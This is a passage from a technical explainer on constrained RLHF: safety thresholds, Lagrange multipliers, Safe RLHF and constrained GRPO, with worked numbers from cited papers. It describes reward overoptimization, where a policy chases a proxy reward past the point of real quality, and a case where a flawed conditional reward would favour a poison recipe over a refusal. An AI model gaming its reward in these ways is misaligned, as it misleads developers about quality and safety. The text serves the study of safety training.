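A threshold can also mark the point where a reward model stops being a good guide. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

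When they trained on either reward alone, measured quality rose and then fell as the reward kept rising. They call a reward's value where quality peaks its proxy point. Because the rewards were correlated, they also fitted a surface that predicts quality from both together. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two proxy points, and using the surface's peak to set the thresholds gave better results.

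Their most successful method minimises the KL divergence from the original model while holding each reward's average at its threshold. It does not add the rewards together, so the developer does not need to set an exchange rate between them. Applying a separate positive affine transform to each reward leaves the best policy unchanged if its threshold is transformed in the same way, and there is no β to adjust.

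This method gave higher quality than a weighted sum, even though Moskovitz and colleagues allowed ten runs to choose the sum's weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Quality leveled off early when the thresholds were 10% too low, and thresholds 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

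Finding the thresholds requires measurements of true quality, which for a real chatbot would mean repeated human evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by searching for the thresholds during a single run, but their method still needs these measurements. They also caution that the range of feasible thresholds in their task was small, which made the search easier.

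Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the approach in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a single learned reward model and a 7-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model stood in for the human evaluators. The constraint kept the learned reward near its threshold, but the larger model's scores continued to change. They conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold.

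Their other measurements may explain this. The learned reward model correctly predicted the larger model's preferences 76% of the time for responses resembling its training data, but 58% of the time for responses containing tokens that were unlikely given that data. Such responses became more common during training. So two policies can have the same average reward but differ in quality, and a threshold found with one may not suit the other. Dai, Chen and colleagues used the method as a baseline, so they may have tuned it less carefully than their own.

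### Paying for one criterion only after another

Conditional rewards apply a threshold to each response instead of to an average. Liu and colleagues define the conditional version of reward k, which depends on reward l reaching a threshold t, as

r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In their mathematics experiment, a response earned the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only if its answer was also correct. Adding this to the correctness reward gives 2 for a short correct answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 0 for any wrong answer. Li and colleagues' scheme of full, half and no credit is this total divided by two. The three outcomes keep the same order for any positive weight on length. If the length reward did not depend on correctness, a short wrong answer would earn as much as a long correct one when the weights are equal.

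Halving the weight on length barely changed the share of overlong responses. With both weights at 1, the conditional reward had a much larger effect on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
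| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The plain length reward was easy to obtain, and the model optimized it early in training, which reduced correctness. The conditional reward mostly prevented that early drop. With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on one. With GRPO, it raised accuracy only on AIME and lowered it on three others.

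The weight on length, w, still matters when comparing whole policies. A policy that gives long answers and is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that gives short answers and is right 50% of the time earns 0.5 · (1 + w). Training favours the less accurate policy if w is above 0.2.

Conditioning helpfulness on safety needs more care, because the formula gives 0 to a response that fails the condition. This works for length, where 0 is the lowest possible reward, but a Bradley-Terry helpfulness score can be negative. If a safe refusal scores −3 and conditional helpfulness is the only reward, a poison recipe that fails the safety condition gets 0 and beats the refusal. The developer has to give failing responses a value below any score a safe response could get. The lower this value, the closer training comes to Dai and colleagues' original requirement that every response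 be safe.

### Is a threshold as arbitrary as a weight?

A limit on expected harm is largely equivalent to a weight, since the best policy under any such limit is also the best policy for some weight. A limit of −10 points is also no easier to justify than a weight of 1.25, because both depend on the harm model's scale.

A limit on the violation rate is easier to justify because it refers to something people can observe. A doctor can judge whether one unsafe answer in 1,000 is acceptable without knowing how any reward model works, and annotators can check the rate by labelling a sample of responses. The limit also keeps its meaning when developers retrain a reward model. The automatic classifier used in training can still be wrong. If it misses a fifth of unsafe responses and never flags a safe one, a measured rate of 1% means the true rate is 1.25%. Training may also raise the share it misses.

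However, a limit doesn't account for how far a model's violation rate is from it. If the limit is 1%, a model with a rate of 0.9% ranks above one with a rate of 0.01% if it is even slightly more helpful, while a model with a rate of 1.1% is unacceptable however helpful it is. Few developers who compared the models directly would defend either result.

Developers can check a proposed limit by calculating the exchange rate it implies. Suppose again that training on helpfulness alone would produce unsafe responses 10% of the time on every prompt, and that β is 1.

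| Limit on unsafe responses | Helpfulness points that offset one unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 |
| 0.01% | 7.0 |

Each tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 points. If the implied rate seems far too high or too low, the developer has a reason to reconsider the limit.

A limit on the overall rate can also hide harm that is concentrated in one area. If 5% of prompts are medical, a model could give unsafe answers to a fifth of them and still meet a limit of 1%, provided it was safe everywhere else. Separate limits for medical and general prompts would prevent this, but they would require choosing another number and collecting more data to check it.

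## The Lagrange multiplier as a weight learned during training

Training under a limit means finding the multiplier λ as well as the policy. The usual approach combines the objective and the limit in one function, called the Lagrangian. With h for helpfulness, c for harm and τ for the limit on average harm, it is

L(π, λ) = expected h − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (expected c − τ)

The constrained problem is the same as

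max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

If a policy's average harm is above τ, L falls without bound as λ grows. If it is below τ, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective. The policy that maximizes this minimum over λ is therefore the best one that meets the harm limit.

Under conditions discussed below, swapping the max and the min gives the same solution. The inner problem is then ordinary RLHF, because for a fixed λ the term λ·τ is a constant. Training methods usually alternate between two updates:

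- Train the policy on the reward h − λ·c, often for only a few steps.
- Estimate its average harm and add α · (average c − τ) to λ, where α is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

In the earlier example, A leads B by 1.5 points on helpfulness, their harm scores are 1.2 and 0, and the limit is 0.6. Suppose α is 1 and each policy update finds the optimum. At λ = 0, A's share is 82% and the average harm is 0.98, so λ rises to 0.38. A's share then falls to 74% and λ rises to 0.67. λ keeps rising until it reaches the implied weight of 1.25, which brings average harm down to the limit.

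### When a limit is equivalent to a weight

A developer who had fixed the weight on harm at 1.25 from the start would have got the same policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives conditions for this equivalence. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, and average harm is linear in them. If some policy also has average harm strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), then a finite optimal multiplier exists, and the optimal policy for that weight is the unique solution of the constrained problem.

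Slater's condition also gives an upper bound on the multiplier. For any policy whose average harm is below the limit by some margin, the best multiplier is at most the objective lost by using that policy instead of the unconstrained optimum, divided by the margin. In the example, always answering B loses 1.70 and has a margin of 0.6, so λ is at most about 2.8.

Without the KL penalty, the equivalence is weaker. At a weight of 1.25, A and B have the same total, so every mixture of them is optimal for the weighted sum. The constrained solution is one of these mixtures, but maximizing the weighted sum could produce any of them.

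Real training meets the conditions only approximately. The set of all policies is convex, because choosing at random between two policies gives another policy. But averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't give that mixture, and the objective isn't concave in the parameters. Developers also estimate harm from samples and take a few gradient steps, whereas the theory assumes an exact optimum. Training under a limit on harm may therefore produce a policy that no fixed weight would have produced, and that policy could be better or worse.

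With a limit on average harm, training sets the weight λ and adjusts it as conditions change. If developers add more dangerous prompts, average harm rises and λ rises with it. If the policy becomes safer, λ falls. A fixed weight would stay the same in both cases, though in principle the limit doesn't make better policies available.

### Scale returns through the updates

Multiplying the harm scores and the limit by a positive number a divides the best multiplier by a, so the effective weight on the original harm scores, a·λ, is the same at the solution. But training has to reach that solution. Each update adds α·a·(average c − τ) to λ, so it changes the effective weight by

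a² · α · (average c − τ)

Doubling the scores makes the effective weight move four times as fast. The table shows the example with α kept at 1.

| Harm scores and limit | Effective weight at the start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 0 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Tripled | 0 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 |

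The correct weight is 1.25 in every row. Doubling the scores happens to help here, but after tripling, the updates never settle, and A's share alternates between 82% and 7%. Latham and Moharrami's analysis explains why. Raising λ by a small amount lowers average harm by that amount times the variance of the harm scores within a prompt, divided by β. Near the solution, the updates therefore settle only if α times this variance, divided by β, is below 2. This quantity is 0.36 for the original scores, 1.44 after doubling and 3.24 after tripling.

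The starting value and any ceiling on λ also depend on the scale. Suppose a developer caps λ at 2 to keep training stable, and a retrained harm model gives scores half as large. The best multiplier is now 2.5, which is above the cap. The effective weight stops at 1 and A's share stops at 57%, so the policy never meets the limit. To reproduce the original run after multiplying the scores by a, the developer has to divide the starting value and the cap by a, and the step size by a².

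### Safe RLHF and its fixed-weight comparison

*Safe RLHF* was an early use of this method for language models. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds. In each round they collected new comparisons and safety labels, trained new helpfulness and harm models, and trained the policy under a limit on average harm. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

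Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise wins, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains reflect the new data and prompts as well as the multiplier.

Unlike the plain update above, the one Dai and colleagues use adds α·λ·(average c − τ) to the logarithm of λ. Rescaling the harm scores by a divides λ by a and multiplies the excess harm by a, so their product stays the same and the effective weight moves at the same speed on any scale. The starting value of λ still matters, and they set it to 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds.

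The scale of the harm scores also affects the result through the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues attach half of the penalty to the helpfulness reward and half to the harm cost, then divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. For a given λ, this is equivalent to training on h − λ·c with a KL coefficient of β·(1 + λ)/2. They used a β of 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.1 when λ is 1. If doubling the harm scores lowers λ to 0.5, the coefficient drops to 0.075 and the policy can drift further from the reference.

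To test whether adapting the weight helps, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on harm: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier.

In theory, some fixed weight should have matched the learned multiplier. The comparison doesn't include a run with the weight fixed at the value the multiplier settled on, which would test whether adaptation itself matters. The grid was also coarse enough to miss the best weight, which could, for example, lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. If the fixed-weight runs used a plain sum, without dividing by 1 + λ, a weight of 100 would also have made the KL penalty negligible beside the reward. The result shows that a developer can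 get a good balance in one run without knowing the right weight, but it is weaker evidence that a changing weight gives a better model than a well-chosen constant.

### Multipliers under GRPO

GRPO complicates the method because it standardises rewards within each group of responses. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) study limits on how often responses violate a rule, with a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Their multipliers and the weight on the main reward always sum to one. The question is whether to add the weighted reward and costs before or after standardising.

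If the developer combines the reward and the weighted costs before normalizing, GRPO divides them all by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the effect of changing one multiplier. The formula includes the covariance of the total with the reward and with each cost, so raising the multiplier on one rule also changes how strongly the reward and the other rules affect the update.

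The components keep their proportions within a group, so the problem arises between groups. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and one rule has a weight of 0.9. In some groups half the responses break the rule, independently of their reward, and in others none do. The table shows the number that multiplies each standardised score.

| | Reward | Rule |
|---|---|---|
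| Add first, half the responses break the rule | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Add first, no response breaks the rule | 1.00 | – |
| Standardise first, half the responses break the rule | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Standardise first, no response breaks the rule | 0.10 | – |

If a developer adds the weighted components and then standardises the sum, the reward returns to full strength in every group without a violation, however small its weight. Girgis and colleagues recommend standardising each component before adding, which keeps its influence at the weight the multipliers specify.

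The paper acknowledges that its method no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. Standardising makes each violation count for less in groups where violations are common. The multiplier still responds to the actual violation rate, so it keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, but another policy that meets the limit might earn more reward.

In their simplest test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery, with a 1% limit on the rate of each violation. Standardising before adding gave more consistent results over five runs, and the violation rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers fell. When they added before standardising, both rates dropped close to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The same mechanism can explain this, because the reward doesn't vary in a group where no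 attempt reaches the goal, so any penalty has full influence.

The driving test trained a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes from images and text. Three requirements each had to hold for at least 99% of routes: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, and going in the right direction. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1, both on ordinary scenes and on harder ones where the car starts off course.

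| Training | Ordinary scenes | Harder scenes | Stayed on drivable area, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Multipliers, add first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Multipliers, standardise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Multipliers with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

PPO, which doesn't standardise within groups, did best on the harder scenes, but it requires training a second network to estimate future rewards. None of the methods reached 99% on the drivable area. The fixed weights are a limited baseline because Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets. When they added the rewards before standardising, the planned routes kept making more progress even as the weight on the main reward approached zero, as expected from the table of influences.

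Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, maximised brevity subject to limits on wrong answers, bad formatting and non-integer answers. One of the baselines was GDPO, which also standardises the rewards before combining them but uses fixed weights.

| Share of correct answers | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, standardise first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
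| Multipliers, add first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Multipliers with PPO | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

Some of the gain over GDPO comes from longer answers. At the largest model size, answers averaged 257 tokens, compared with 127 for GDPO. Different fixed weights might have produced the same balance. The 8-point gain at the smallest size is more convincing because the answer lengths were almost equal.

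### Getting the last model right

Even with a reasonable step size, alternating updates can circle the solution. While λ is low, the policy becomes more harmful, which drives λ up until the policy becomes overcautious and λ falls again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a simple example in which one player picks x to maximise x·y and another picks y to minimise it, so the solution is x = y = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, each simultaneous gradient step of size 0.1 moves the pair 0.5% further from the solution.

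The average of the successive points can still converge, but that is little use to a developer who deploys the last model and can't average networks meaningfully. Li and colleagues therefore use optimistic updates, which anticipate the next change. In their language-model experiment, they replace the current gradient for the multiplier with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If excess harm falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, so λ rises more slowly before the policy overshoots.

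They prove that if each policy update is exact, the distance of the last policy and multiplier from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For networks, the result holds only up to an error that depends on how inexact the updates are, and it needs further assumptions about the network. Their example step sizes depend on the largest possible score, so a developer still has to know the scale.

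Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the helpfulness and harm models released with *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive helpfulness, while the plain version was less safe. They chose large step sizes to make the plain version unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in *Safe RLHF*. The test therefore shows that optimism helps when training is unstable, but not how often training is unstable at ordinary settings.

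Latham and Moharrami avoid the problem by treating λ as the only unknown. They work with a fixed set of comparisons from two sources, such as the general public and a group whose welfare needs protection, and fit one reward to each. The formula for the optimal policy gives the average of the constrained reward for any λ. Their cautious version tightens the limit to allow for estimation error, then finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The resulting policy meets the true limit with high probability.

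Repeatedly halving the interval that contains λ also removes the scale problem, because each step depends only on whether the policy meets the limit, not by how much. In the running example, λ lies between 0 and 2.8, and ten halvings narrow this to a range of 0.003. With doubled scores, the starting interval is half as wide, and the search tests the same effective weights. However, the method needs exact averages, which a developer can compute when choosing among a few candidate responses but not when a model can write anything.

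Latham and Moharrami's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF has only two candidate responses per prompt. It maximises the safety score and requires average helpfulness to rise 70% of the way from the reference policy's level to the highest level possible with those candidates. On about 74,000 training pairs, the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.648, which is 0.0006 short of the requirement. On about 7,000 test pairs, helpfulness was −0.629, which met it. The same fitted rewards chose and scored the responses, so the scores show that the search works but not that people would find the responses safer. The experiment used a step size that varied with the distance from the limit, and Latham and Moharrami note that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of step size.

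Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) describe a related method that trains directly on comparisons in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. They first train a model on helpfulness comparisons alone. They then train a second model on harm comparisons so that its log-odds differ from the first model's by λ/β times the harm gap. For example, if annotators find A more harmful than B 90% of the time, and λ and β are both 1, the second model's odds of producing A rather than B are one-ninth of the first model's. This avoids training separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. Du and colleagues report results comparable to those of P-SACPO, an earlier method that needs the best multiplier as an input. The equivalence between limits and weights would lead one to expect this.

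### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against learning a multiplier at all. They object that it takes tuning, makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training. Their objective uses a constant λ:

expected h − λ · max(0, expected c − τ)

The objective also includes the usual KL penalty. Unlike a weighted sum, a penalty on harm above the limit doesn't reward the policy for reducing harm further once it meets the limit. Any λ at or above the best multiplier therefore gives the constrained optimum. In the running example, λ = 2 and λ = 20 both bring A's share to exactly 50%, while λ = 1 leaves it at 57%. Increasing the harm scale doesn't prevent the policy from reaching the optimum, but reducing it can. If the harm scores and the limit are halved, λ = 2 has the same effect as λ = 1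 did on the original scale.

The developer still has to choose a large enough penalty. Pandit and colleagues state in a theorem that the excess harm is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is a bound on the absolute value of the helpfulness scores. If scores can be as low as −R_max, two policies' scores can differ by 2·R_max, so λ should be at least 2·R_max/ε. With scores between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 200. Both R_max and ε depend on the reward models' units. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty and test whether it works. A very large one would make training jerky, since the full penalty switches on or off whenever the estimated average crosses the limit.

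They also claim that no such guarantee is possible with a multiplier. Results from Latham and Moharrami (2026) and Li and colleagues (2026) contradict this, at least in theory, when there is a KL penalty.

Human evaluators preferred Pandit and colleagues' model in about 60% of comparisons on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because they also replaced the harm model with a classifier trained on safe-or-unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues had found that harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's outputs in place of their own harm model, so the classifier's quality probably matters a great deal.

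### Can safe prompts pay for unsafe ones?

A single multiplier responds only to the average harm score over all prompts. Suppose half the training prompts are ordinary questions with an average score of −3, and the limit on the overall average is 0. The policy can then average +3 on the dangerous half. If the developer adds ordinary questions until they make up 80% of the prompts, the policy can average +12 on the dangerous ones. The extra questions lower the overall average, so λ falls and the model becomes more likely to answer the same dangerous requests.

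Pandit and colleagues raise this objection when they argue that the multiplier would need tuning for each prompt. But their penalty also applies to the average, as they acknowledge, so it allows the same offsetting. Applying max(0, c − τ) to each response before averaging would prevent the offsetting, because a very safe answer would then count the same as one exactly at the limit.

One argument for a single multiplier is that it applies the same exchange rate between harm and helpfulness on every prompt, so the policy accepts harm only where it gains the most helpfulness. If one point of harm is equally bad on every prompt and only the total matters, separate limits would give up helpfulness without reducing total harm. The argument fails if the harm scale differs between topics, or if the people who receive the dangerous answers are not the ones who benefit from the safe ones.

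A compromise is to set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of prompt. Latham and Moharrami extend their analysis to several limits, if a single policy can meet all of them with some margin. Their halving method doesn't work with several multipliers because there is no single interval to halve. Setting each multiplier also requires enough prompts of that kind to estimate average harm, which rules out a separate limit for every prompt.
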